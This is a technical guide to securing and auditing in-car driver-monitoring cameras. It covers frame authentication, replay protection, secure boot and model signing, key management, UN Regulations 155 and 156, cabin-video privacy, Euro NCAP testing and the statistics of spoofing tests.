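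Pairing also delays the start of driver monitoring. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes an optional mode that halves the number of handshake operations. MIPI scheduled version 1.1 of the first two specifications for mid-2026 and the companion specifications that fully enable the faster mode for later that year. Only MIPI members can access the security specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for flaws.

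### A tag on every frame

Once the devices share a session key, K, the camera can calculate a message authentication code for each frame:

tag = MAC(K, n ‖ frame)

where n is the frame's number and ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined together. The computer performs the same calculation and compares the results. Changing one pixel gives a completely different tag. An attacker without the key would have to guess among 2¹²⁸ possible values for a 16-byte tag, which is hopeless.

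Cameras often send a checksum as well, but it is no substitute for authentication. It uses no secret key, so anyone can recalculate it after changing a picture. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* describes a checksum to detect transmission errors, a frame counter to detect lost or duplicated frames, and a timeout to detect missing data.

A checksum and an authentication tag can still be useful together. The camera applies the security protection before adding the checksum. If a frame arrives with a wrong checksum, the likely cause is electrical noise. If the checksum is right but the tag is wrong, somebody may have altered the frame and recalculated the checksum, or the keys may not match.

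The extra data is negligible. A camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces

1920 × 1080 × 12 × 30 = 746,496,000 bits a second

or about 746 megabits. One 16-byte tag per frame adds 128 × 30 = 3,840 bits a second, which is under 4 kilobits, or 0.0005 per cent. The specification also allows a tag on every message. If each row of the picture travels as a separate message, the tags add 4.1 megabits a second, still only 0.6 per cent. In return, the computer can detect a false row as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the rest of the frame.

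Calculating the tags takes more work. The usual methods divide the picture into 16-byte blocks, so this camera has to process 194,400 blocks per frame, or 5.8 million a second. A simple circuit that needs 11 clock cycles per block would have to run continuously at 64 MHz or more. That speed is modest for a modern chip, but *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2025) points out that image sensors have strict limits on power and heat.

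MIPI therefore offers two sets of algorithms. One uses AES-CMAC, has no encryption and suits sensors with limited hardware. The other uses AES-GMAC, can also encrypt the video and is for sensors with dedicated security circuits. The first set is enough for a driver monitor's safety. Encryption adds privacy by preventing anyone who taps the cable from watching the people in the car.

A maker can also save power by protecting only part of each frame, or by varying the level of protection from frame to frame. This would be a bad trade-off in a driver monitor. If a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves one frame in ten without an authentication tag, an attacker can replace three frames a second. If a single attentive frame resets the monitor's timer, that is enough to keep resetting it.

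Frame authentication has two other limits. It detects interference that corrupts data on the cable, but not light or interference that changes pixel values inside the sensor, because the camera calculates the tag after the change and so gives the altered picture a valid tag. It also cannot stop an attacker from cutting the cable or jamming it so that no frame passes the check. The computer should respond as it would to losing sight of the driver's face, by warning the driver and withholding assistance, because otherwise jamming would be an easy way to disable the monitor.

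Occasional failures are normal. If the cable corrupts one bit in a trillion, about one frame in 40,000 will fail its check, or one every 22 minutes. The monitor can ignore a single lost frame.

### Why a recording fails

An authentication tag alone does not stop a replay. An attacker can record 30 seconds of authentic video while the driver is watching the road and play it back ten minutes later, and every frame's tag will still be valid.

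The frame number prevents this. If the recording contains frames 1,000 to 1,899 and the computer has already accepted frame 19,000, it rejects them all because their numbers are too low. The attacker cannot renumber them, because the tag covers the number as well as the picture.

The counter has to be large enough not to repeat while the same key is in use. A 16-bit counter at 30 frames a second returns to zero after 36 minutes, and old frames then become acceptable again if the key has not changed. A 32-bit counter lasts about four and a half years and takes only 4 bytes per frame. The counter may also restart when the car does, so yesterday's frame 1,000 could pass as today's. Generating a new session key at every start prevents this, because tags made with the old key fail the check.

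Delay is harder to detect. An attacker with a device on the cable could store the live frames and pass them on at 29 a second instead of 30. Every tag would be correct and the frame numbers would be consecutive, but after 90 seconds the computer would be working with frames 3 seconds old. A driver who looked down would get the warning 3 seconds late. A timeout that only looks for gaps between frames might miss this, so the computer should also compare the frame numbers with its own clock.

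### Detecting forgeries without a key

Before the camera specifications existed, engineers proposed using machine learning to detect forged cabin video. In one 2022 design, a neural network checked each frame for splicing and copy-move forgery before the distraction and drowsiness software received it. Splicing pastes in part of another picture, while copy-move forgery copies one part of a picture over another part of the same picture.

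A forgery detector needs no keys and no new camera, so a maker could add it to older cars with a software update. But it gives only a probability that a frame is forged, whereas an authentication tag gives a definite answer. At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags one genuine frame in a thousand raises a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. It also recognises only forgeries that leave traces in the picture. It would miss a replayed recording of the real driver, which has no pasted or copied parts, but a counter would catch the replay at once.

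The 2022 design was meant for monitors that share a computer with the car's entertainment system, which is connected to the outside world. An attacker who has taken over that computer can get around frame authentication by changing the pictures after the computer has checked their tags. A forgery detector could in principle still catch the changes, but the attacker could probably switch it off. For a new car, authenticated frames and a well-protected computer are a better choice than a forgery detector.

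### Checking the software and the model

In a secure start-up, each program checks the next one before running it. The chip's permanent memory, which nobody can change, holds the first program and the maker's public key or a hash of that key. The first program checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system. That program then checks the operating system, which checks the driver-monitoring software. If any signature is wrong, the computer either halts or runs a basic recovery program.

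The gaze model has to be part of this chain. It is often a separate data file, so a maker that signs only its programs could leave an attacker free to swap the model. The software should check the copy it has loaded into memory. If it checks the file on disk instead, someone might replace that file before the software loads it.

Settings need protection too, because if someone raises the time limit for the warning or changes the stored angle of the camera by 6 degrees, the monitor misjudges the driver even though every program is genuine. The maker can sign the time limit in advance. The camera angle is different in every car, so the car's own computer has to protect it with a tag after the factory or workshop measures it.

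The value of a signature depends on how carefully the release team decides what to sign. Before signing, the team should compare the file's hash with the one in the test record to confirm that it is the exact file that passed the trigger search and the other tests. If an engineer retrains or compresses the model after the tests, even slightly, the hash changes and the new file needs testing again.

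The monitor then sends its result to the assistance system over the car's internal network. The older version of the most common network, CAN, carries at most 8 bytes per message, so a 16-byte tag does not fit. One solution is to send only part of the tag. With 3 bytes, each guess has a one in 16.8 million chance of being correct. An attacker making 100 attempts a second would need about 47 hours on average to forge one message, and the next genuine report would correct it within a fraction of a second. The receiving computer should still count failed tags, since thousands of failures in an hour are strong evidence of an attack.

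Each message needs a counter, as each frame does, because an old report that the driver was attentive is just as useful to an attacker as a forged one. The receiver should also treat a missing message as a fault. If the assistance system assumed that the driver was attentive whenever no report arrived, an attacker would only need to block the messages.

### Who holds the keys

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it | How to replace it |
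|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's private key | The camera chip | Imitate that camera | Fit a new camera |
| Session key | Camera and computer | Forge video until the car switches off | Happens at every start |
| Network key | Every computer that sends or checks the messages | Forge reports in that car | The maker or a workshop installs a new one |
| Software-signing key | The maker | Sign malicious software for every car | A reserve key that cars already trust signs its successor |
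| Storage key | A security chip in the car | Read that car's stored data | Create a new key and erase or re-encrypt the data |

Tags and signatures differ in who can forge them. A device needs the secret key to check a tag, so any device that can check one can also make one. If ten computers share the network key, an attacker who takes over the least secure one can forge the driver monitor's reports. A signature avoids this because the car holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Makers use tags for video and network messages because tags are much faster to calculate than signatures.

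Each car should have its own keys. If a million cars share one network key, someone who extracts it from a scrapped car can forge messages in all of them. Some makers may prefer to calculate each car's key from a master key and the car's serial number, so they don't have to store a million keys. The master key then needs as much protection as the software-signing key. Both belong in dedicated hardware that can use them without revealing them, and no employee acting alone should be able to use either key.

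Suppliers often create the first keys, since the camera factory installs the camera's private key. Only the carmaker can obtain approval under UN Regulation 155, but it must show that it manages the risks from its suppliers, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. The agency points to contracts as a way to do this. A contract could state who creates the keys, whether any copies exist and how soon the supplier must report a leak.

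An independent garage that fits a new camera must be able to pair it with the car, but if anyone could do so, a driver could pair a tampered one. The garage could send the camera's certificate to the maker's server, which would check it and authorise the pairing for that car only. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) has amended the rules on access to repair information and secure access to a car's diagnostic data. A maker should check that its pairing procedure gives independent garages the access they are entitled to.

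Keys and algorithms also have to last as long as the car. If a camera's certificate expires after ten years, the driver's monitor could stop working for a reason unrelated to safety. Checking the expiry date when a workshop fits the camera is safer than checking it at every start. The maker cannot replace the start-up program, which is in permanent memory, so the program should support a second signature method in case researchers break the first.

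### Updates under UN Regulation 156

An encrypted connection to the maker's server does not show whether an update is valid or whether someone has broken into the server, as Justin Cappos, who started The Update Framework project, explains in eWeek's *How The Update Framework Improves Security of Software Updates*. The car has to check a signature on the update itself.

Uptane adapts this approach to vehicles by using two sources of signed information. One is a list of all genuine software, which the maker signs with keys kept offline. The other is an online service that specifies which software a particular car should install. The car installs a file only if both sources list it with the same hash. An attacker who breaks into the online service can only choose from software the maker has already approved.

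A signature check still accepts old software. Version 7 of a driver monitor might have a flaw that version 8 corrects, but version 7 still has a valid signature. The usual protection is a number in the car's security chip that can only increase, and the car refuses any version below it. Because the car may need version 7 again if version 8 fails to start, it should keep the number at 7 until version 8 has started and passed its own checks, then raise it to 8. Automotive Grade Linux's *Update (Over The Air)* describes an open-source system for cars that keeps the previous version for this kind of recovery and signs the hashes through Uptane. If a fault in version 8 appears months later, the maker can release the old code again as version 9, provided that it also corrects the original flaw.

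UN Regulation 156 sets the legal requirements. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original version from 2021, defines software as including data as well as instructions, and an update as including changes to settings. A new gaze model or a longer warning time therefore counts as an update. Its main security provisions are:

- The maker has to protect updates so as to "reasonably prevent" tampering, both before and during the update process.
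- The car has to be able to return to the previous version after a failed wireless update, or enter a safe state.
- The maker has to keep records of every version, including hashes or similar data that show whether the software has changed.
- The maker's update management system needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years.

The original version of the regulation does not say how to protect an update. NIST's *Software Update*, a catalogue of security features for connected devices, lists signatures, certificates and checksums as ways to check where an update came from. A checksum alone would be a bad choice, for the same reason as on the camera cable. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), which gives the regulation's full text, also does not explicitly ban returning to old versions. An assessor could argue that an outdated version is one of the "invalid updates"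 that the maker has to prevent, but makers should add a version check regardless.

A more important provision for retrained models requires the maker to assess whether an update changes the car so much that the earlier approval tests no longer cover it. A new gaze model may change every measurement the monitor makes, even if the program around it stays the same, so relying on tests of the old model would be hard to justify.

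The 01 series of amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply it, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The amendments introduce requirements for using the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) explains. This number identifies the software that a car needs to comply with a particular UN regulation. Its use was optional under the original version. An early draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), proposed making it compulsory and letting countries phase out new registrations without it by 2028.

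An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic socket and look up which software the car should have. This helps find cars that missed an update, but it doesn't prove the software is genuine, since a tampered program could report the correct number. The number is trustworthy only if secure start-up has already checked the program that reports it.

GlobalAutoRegs notes that makers may have to change their update management systems to meet the 01 series. Its *UN R156* (2026) lists a proposal for non-binding guidance on showing compliance. Another proposal would add software identification to a group of other regulations, including Regulation 171 on Level 2 assistance, which would connect the identification number more directly to driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party was still considering that proposal after its twenty-sixth session.

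In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied since 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers update approved features after registration.

### Cabin video as personal data

A cabin camera records people's faces and habits, so its video is personal data under EU law. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 sets stricter limits on driver distraction warning systems, which may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need to operate. They must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties may never have access to it.

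A driver monitor that complies with the law should have little video to encrypt, because it needs only a few frames in working memory and perhaps some measurements, such as how long the driver has been looking down. A maker could easily store video of whole trips if the law and its own design allowed it, since an hour of video would take 336 gigabytes raw but only 0.9 gigabytes when compressed to 2 megabits a second.

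Some cars use the same camera for other purposes, such as video calls or recording a break-in. Encryption protects any stored video from someone who removes the memory from a scrapped car, as long as the key is in a separate security chip. It also makes deletion quick, because erasing the key makes the video unreadable. It does not protect the video from someone who has taken over the running computer, because that computer can decrypt it.

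Encryption also does not protect drivers from the maker's own staff, because the people who label pictures have to see them. The maker can limit what they see by cropping each picture to the face, removing the time and place, and preventing downloads. It can also log every picture each employee opens and have someone outside the labelling team review the log. These measures make misuse easier to discover, but a labeller can still photograph the screen.

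The limit on keeping data conflicts with the wish to retrain the model. The most useful pictures for retraining come from customers' cars, especially pictures where the monitor made a mistake, but the compulsory system has to delete them. A maker that wants to keep them would probably have to create a separate function with its own legal basis, such as the driver's consent. Consent is awkward in a car because passengers and other drivers have not given it, and the driver can withdraw it later. If the driver withdraws it, the maker has to find and delete that person's pictures, but it is less clear whether it also has to retrain a model that has already learned from them.

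Protecting contributors' identities can also conflict with screening for poisoned data, which depends on knowing which pictures came from the same person. The team can give each person a random code and store the list linking codes to names separately, with different access rights. The team can then use the code to find a suspicious contributor's pictures or to delete those of someone who has withdrawn consent.

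Using paid volunteers avoids most of these difficulties. Cheng and colleagues collected about 358 pictures per person, and at that rate a set of 100,000 pictures would need around 280 people. But pictures of volunteers in a parked car would not show anyone falling asleep on a motorway, and they may not include anyone with the unusual glasses that cause false alarms. A maker could use volunteers for most of the training set and ask a few customers for permission to use specific pictures in which the monitor failed.

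Rules outside Europe may develop differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told a UN working party in May 2026 that it saw a need for a dedicated international regulation on vehicle data security, and offered to propose a basic framework by February 2028. Until such a regulation exists, a maker that trains a single model for several markets must track which country each picture came from and which rules apply to it.

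## Auditing the system before approval

A maker may have done all the work described so far and still be wrong about how well it succeeded, so somebody independent should examine the evidence before the car goes on sale. People in the car industry use the word "audit" for at least four different checks:

| What the audit examines | Who does it | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's security processes | The approval authority or a test company it appoints | Written procedures, supplier contracts, records of past decisions | A weak product from a well-run company |
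| The vehicle | The same bodies, often together with the maker, or hired security testers | A working car, design documents, earlier test results | Attacks that nobody tried, including unknown triggers |
| Training data and models | Usually the maker's own staff or a specialist it hires | Records of origin, label checks, trigger searches | A false face in front of a sound model |
| Privacy | The maker's data protection officer or a data-protection authority | Maps of where data goes, deletion tests, access logs | Any deception that exposes no personal data |

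A monitor that accepts photographs could pass three of these audits if its maker had orderly procedures, clean training data and a camera that stores no video. Only a tester who tried a photograph in the car would find the fault, and that tester would be unlikely to find a backdoor.

### The certificate for the maker's processes

UN Regulation 155 requires the process audit and some testing of the vehicle. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), includes amendments up to 10 January 2025.

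Before a carmaker can get a new vehicle type approved, it needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which it handles security risks. It must show the authority how it identifies and rates risks, tests vehicles, manages its suppliers and responds to attacks. These processes must cover development and production, and continue until the last vehicle of that type is off the road.

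An auditor can learn more by following one batch of purchased training pictures through the company than by reading only the procedures. The auditor can ask who approved the supplier, who checked the labels, and what happened to the pictures that failed. If the written procedure says that two people must approve every model, the auditor can ask who approved the last three.

The certificate lasts up to three years, although the authority can check again at any time and withdraw it. A maker that retrains its gaze model every three months would release 12 models in that period. The maker must notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its security performance or the required documents, but the maker first decides whether a retrained model counts as such a change. An auditor should ask how the maker decides and look at a case where it chose not to notify the authority.

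### Approval of the vehicle type

The authority then examines the particular type of car. In its guidelines, the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) separates this assessment from the process audit and provides a report form for each.

The authority or its test company first reviews documents, including the risk assessment, the description of the countermeasures and the maker's test results. It must also test a vehicle to check that the maker has implemented the documented measures. It tests a sample of these measures, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rates as high.

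The maker's own risk ratings have a lot of influence over what gets tested. For example, a team that rates feasibility only by the attacker's distance would give a driver's false face a low risk value. An authority that relied on this rating would probably spend its time on wireless attacks. If it instead chose 10 of 100 documented measures at random, it would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving out liveness detection. The auditor should therefore examine how the maker arrived at its low ratings before choosing the sample.

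Under UNECE's rules, the authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, the maker's testing was insufficient, or the maker has not supplied enough information. The maker and its suppliers must provide enough evidence for a proper check, even if it includes trade secrets, and the authority must keep it confidential.

The authority's staff need cyber-security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. The regulation does not mention skill in machine learning, so a capable network specialist might accept a weak adversarial test as proof that a model is robust. An authority without the right expertise should appoint a test company that has it.

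One authority can currently issue the certificate while another approves the car. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would make it easier to compare what the maker promised with what it built. A paper the UK submitted a month earlier warned of "huge consequences" for makers that use several authorities. The UK has also drafted a way to approve components separately. A driver-monitor supplier could then show its camera's security once for several makers, but each maker would still have to show how its car responds when the camera fails.

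### Does the threat list cover poisoned data and deceived cameras?

Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every maker must consider, with countermeasures for each. It does not mention cameras, training data or machine learning. Four items come close:

| Item in the list | Attack it could cover | Listed countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3, interference with sensors | Signal injection | Security controls on systems with remote access | Does not keep light or radio signals away from a sensor |
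| 20.3, circumventing monitoring systems | A forged report of attention | Access control, possibly with comparison of data sources | The examples concern messages and usage records |
| 27.1, hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | A purchased model with a backdoor | Good practice in development | Contains nothing specific to trained models |
| 32.1, manipulating what a sensor measures | A false face | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access | The driver is allowed to be there |

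The last item is the best argument that the regulation covers camera spoofing. UNECE's example is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. A photograph placed in front of a cabin camera works in much the same way, leaving the electronics alone but falsifying what they measure. The list also includes falsified mileage, which owners commit on their own cars, so a maker cannot easily argue that the regulation does not cover attacks by the driver.

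If a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must provide another. Locking the diagnostic port, for example, would not be an adequate defence against a fake face shown to a camera.

In the list, "spoofing" refers only to false messages, such as those from imaginary vehicles or false satellite-navigation signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that countries voted 35 to none in June 2023 to adopt better explanations and examples of spoofing, but the list still does not include false faces.

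Poisoned training data matches the listed threats less closely. The items on insiders and server break-ins concern servers "related to vehicles in the field", and a labelling contractor's computer is not one of these. The maker must still consider "any other relevant risk". Researchers have shown that a piece of tape can activate a backdoor in a gaze model, so it is hard to call poisoning irrelevant to a driver monitor. But such a general obligation works only if the maker or the authority thinks of poisoning.

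China's compulsory vehicle security standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to types approved earlier from 1 January 2028. Like the UN regulation, it covers the maker's management system. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. None of these four areas covers what a camera sees, so a car could pass the tests with a monitor that is easy to spoof.

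### Who checks the training data?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals more directly with trained models. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, and manufacturers have to follow it only if a contract or law requires it.

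The specification focuses on machine learning. ISO says it is meant to help makers construct a "convincing safety assurance claim" that there is no unreasonable risk. The maker of a driver monitor might claim that ordinary objects do not cause the gaze model to classify an inattentive driver as attentive. It would then break this claim into smaller ones, such as claims about glasses, hats and lighting, and provide evidence for each.

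An auditor looks for gaps between the claims and the evidence. High accuracy on normal pictures does not support a claim that the model has no backdoors. A trigger search supports that claim, but mainly for backdoors with a single target direction. Records of where the pictures came from add some support, though none of this evidence proves that the model is clean.

The contents list in ISO's draft of August 2024 includes a chapter on data, which gives an auditor a recognised reason to ask how the maker selected and checked its pictures. The specification gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, which could be a problem if the maker uses another model to label pictures or generate synthetic ones. It also leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the auditor needs to consult research papers on how to test for backdoors. ISO has listed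 the specification as "to be revised" since February 2026, so an auditor should record which edition the maker used.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is more specific about the threats. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. These three categories cover most of the attacks on a gaze model.

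However, Article 15 does not apply directly to a driver monitor that is a safety component of an approved vehicle, because Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain future rules under those laws, but the distraction-warning rule dates from 2023, before the Act. A maker could therefore comply with both the Act and that rule without searching its model for a backdoor. An auditor can still use Article 15 as a list of questions, as long as the report doesn't present it as a legal requirement for the car.

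Under Regulation 155, any material the maker opens for inspection at approval must remain available for at least ten years after production ends, so an auditor can ensure the training records are kept by asking to inspect them. The hashes, label measurements and records of origin are the most useful to include. Keeping every picture would be harder to justify, because participants can withdraw their consent.

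### Checking what happens to the video

A car can pass its security audit and be certified even if its maker handles cabin video unlawfully, because Regulation 155 leaves privacy law unaffected.

A privacy auditor starts by asking the maker to show where each camera frame goes, how long it stays there and who can see it. The auditor can then drive the car, switch it off and have a specialist examine its storage. Monitoring the car's network connection during the drive shows whether it sends anything to the maker's servers. The connection is probably encrypted, so the auditor may not be able to see what was sent and would then need the server logs as well.

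This audit also overlaps with the security tests. UNECE's threat list includes personal data leaking when a car changes hands, so both auditors should check that a reset deletes the previous owner's data.

Requirements for security logging and data retention can conflict. Regulation 155 requires the car to provide data that helps investigators analyse an attack, while the compulsory distraction warning must not keep data it no longer needs. A maker could perhaps satisfy both with a separate security log that records the time, the failed check and the software version, but no pictures. If different auditors check the two requirements separately, one may ask for more logging and the other for less, so they should agree on the log's contents before the maker builds it.

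### Do official tests try to deceive the monitor?

Euro NCAP, whose ratings are voluntary, publishes its driver-monitoring tests in detail. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points before 2026 and that driver monitoring is now worth 25.

The maker first sends Euro NCAP a dossier of its own results, at least two months before testing. A laboratory then checks a selection of the claims. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), updated in July, describes how:

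- The test driver watches the road for four seconds, then looks at a place such as the glovebox for up to five seconds, while driving at 20 to 80 km/h.
- In some tests the driver turns their head and in others moves mainly their eyes.
- To imitate sleep, the driver closes their eyes for up to seven seconds.
- In each warning or intervention test, the driver wears a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask, chosen at random.
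- If the camera is behind the steering wheel, the driver grips the top of the wheel for at least ten seconds to block its view.

The procedure includes no test in which an inattentive driver tries to look attentive, and none that uses photographs, masks of other people's faces, altered images or sensor interference.

Even the test of repeated glances follows the maker's own rules. The maker declares how long a driver must look at the road to reset the running total, and the test driver keeps every glance at the road shorter than that. The test therefore shows whether the system works as the maker described, but not how easily a driver could learn to avoid warnings, which the American Automobile Association's evasion test did show.

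Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires the driver monitor to work for people of different ages, heights and skin colours, by day and night, and when they wear clear glasses or a protective mask. It doesn't have to work through dark sunglasses, but if it can't, it must tell the driver within ten seconds. The audible warning can be limited to once per journey, with a visual message afterwards. These warnings depend on the monitor detecting that it has lost track of the driver, so a good fake would not trigger them.

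The grading of Level 2 assistance has a similar gap. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives points for monitoring distraction only if the car refuses to start the assistance when something completely blocks the monitor. If the monitor stops working during a drive, the car must end the assistance within ten seconds. A car can also earn points for locking out a driver after three distractions within 30 minutes. But a photograph of an attentive driver would prevent all of these rules from taking effect.

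Euro NCAP knows that predictable tests have limits. One of its representatives told Auto Express that "there is a formula to get five stars" and that testers would add variations to driver-assistance scenarios from 2026. Random gaze directions and accessories make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one exact test, but they do not represent a driver who watches how the monitor reacts and then tries something else. Laboratories already have the car, the driver and the equipment, so adding a few randomly chosen fakes would probably cost little compared with the rest of the programme.

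Legal requirements also tend to address ordinary errors rather than attacks. *Technical requirements for the driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) systems*, an annex to the EU's 2021 rule on drowsiness warnings, requires designers to "avoid or minimise the system error rate under real driving conditions". The newer distraction rule does not require liveness detection.

The rules for Level 2 assistance offer a stronger basis for a deception test. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) mentions foreseeable "misuse or abuse" in its introduction and requires the maker to demonstrate its measures against misuse to the authority. Approval combines an audit of the maker's documents with track and public-road tests, followed by monitoring in service. An authority could reasonably ask to see the monitor reject a false face, and a maker that had never tried one would struggle to show that its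 measures worked.

The 2025 draft of China's Level 2 standard also covered foreseeable misuse. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether laboratories use fakes in their tests under it will depend on how they interpret misuse.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative also asked in January whether anyone had evaluated the safety of UN Regulation 171 before amending it again. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and did not correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the UN working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Results from deception tests would be useful because they would show whether the requirement to prevent misuse has any practical effect.

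### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers try to deceive a monitor 300 times and fail every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For a success rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For other large samples, a convenient approximation is

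upper limit ≈ 3 / number of attempts

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests 10 recordings for each place the driver looks and 43 for each kind of obstruction. These may be enough to show that a monitor generally works, but 10 failed attempts to deceive it would be weak evidence that it resists deception, because a fake that works a quarter of the time could still fail 10 times in a row.

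The limit applies only to the kinds of fake that the testers tried. Three hundred failed attempts with printed photographs do not show how well the system detects solid masks. If the testers divide 300 attempts equally among six kinds of fake, they have only 50 of each, and the upper limit for each kind is 5.8 per cent. To bring the limit for every kind below 1 per cent, they need about 1,800 attempts. At two minutes each, these would take 60 hours, which is reasonable for a model that will go into a million cars.

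Using more masks, people and lighting conditions would be better than repeating the same attempt, because repeated attempts are not independent. Suppose the testers try each of ten masks 30 times. If a given mask either always works or never does, the other 29 tries add no information. The test has then sampled only ten masks, so even if none of them works, up to 26 per cent of similar masks might still deceive the monitor.

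An attack success rate of 1 per cent may also be too high. A driver who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After one success, the driver can keep using whatever worked.

If one attack attempt in 300 succeeds, the testers should stop and repeat it under the same conditions, even though that success raises the upper limit on the estimated success rate only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent. If the repeated attempt works 20 times out of 20, they have found a reliable attack, and the average over all 300 attempts matters little.

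Testers also need to run each test without the fake. Euro NCAP's guide values for detection, which are not pass marks, are 80 per cent for most long distractions and 40 per cent for sleep. A monitor that detected 40 per cent of sleeping drivers would miss six out of ten without any deception. If a tester closed their eyes, used a fake and got no warning, the monitor might have failed to warn them even without the fake.

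The same calculation applies to false alarms, which a stricter liveness check would increase. For distraction, the guide value is 0.05 false alerts an hour. The guidance suggests 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, divided between day and night. If there is no false alert in 60 hours, the upper limit on the rate is 3 / 60 = 0.05 an hour, so the shortest suggested test is just long enough. For sleep, the guide value is 0.005 an hour. Showing that with the same confidence would take 600 hours without a false alert, three times the longest suggested test.

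### An auditor's checklist

An auditor who asks only for the maker's summary will mostly learn what the maker already believes. The following evidence is harder to produce without doing the work. If an item is missing, the auditor should record the question as unanswered, not as passed.

| Evidence to ask for | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment, with reasons for every low rating | The maker dismissed the false face because the attacker has to be in the car |
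| Records of origin for a batch of pictures that the auditor chooses | Nobody knows who supplied or labelled some of the data |
| The measurements behind a sample of gaze labels, signed on the day of recording | Someone changed a target's stored position before the labels were calculated |
| Every trigger search and accessory test on the gaze model, including failed runs | The maker kept retraining until a model with a backdoor happened to pass |
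| The hashes of the tested model and of the model running in the car | The maker changed the model after the tests |
| Liveness results for each kind of fake and each group of drivers | A good average hides one fake that always works or a group that the monitor often rejects |
| The full log of deception attempts, with matching runs without a fake | The testers counted repeats as independent attempts or blamed a fake for an ordinary miss |
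| Results from attackers who knew how the defence worked | The defence stops only people who don't know about it |
| A demonstration of the car losing sight of the driver while assistance is active | The car keeps steering without a working monitor |
| A test with replayed video and a substitute camera, including after a restart | The computer accepts old frames or a camera from another car |
| The list of people who can sign a model, with a log of recent signatures | One employee can release an altered model alone |
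| An examination of the car's storage and server logs after a test drive | The system keeps or sends cabin video that it should have deleted |

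## Detecting and correcting attacks on cars in service

An audit examines the car before it goes on sale. Drivers may later find new ways to trick the system, and each retrained gaze model may have a fault that the previous one did not. The maker has to detect these problems in customers' cars, usually without seeing any images from them.

### What to watch for

Most of the useful warning signs are numbers that the car can calculate for itself:

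| Warning sign | Can the check run in the car without sending images? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze that hardly varies over a whole trip | Yes, the car sends only a flag | Sunglasses, an eye condition, an empty motorway |
| Sensors that disagree, such as a face on camera and an empty seat | Yes, the car sends the time and the sensors involved | A faulty seat sensor |
| Failed authentication tags | Yes, the car sends a count | A damaged cable, or a new camera that the workshop didn't pair |
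| An unexpected model version | Yes, the car sends the model's hash and a server looks it up | An interrupted update |
| A sudden change across the fleet | No, a server has to compare many cars, but it needs only counts | New software, or sunglasses in summer |

A liveness check must give a result within seconds, but a check for unvarying gaze can use data from the whole trip. The car measures how much the eyes move relative to the head and stores only that measurement. It is suspicious if the eyes show no more movement than the camera's measurement noise for twenty minutes.

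Comparing cars may also help to distinguish a false face from a backdoor. False faces sit in slightly different positions from car to car, so the reported gaze should vary too. A backdoor with a fixed target would make gaze readings across the fleet cluster around one direction.

Successful deception also reduces the number of warnings. If a car that gave four warnings per hour of assistance gives none for a month, the driver may have become more careful or may have found a way to trick the system. The maker can notice the drop only if it counts hours of use as well as warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, is a good guide to what to collect. The regulator asked for software versions, weekly warning counts and the distance driven with assistance on, none of which requires a picture of the driver.

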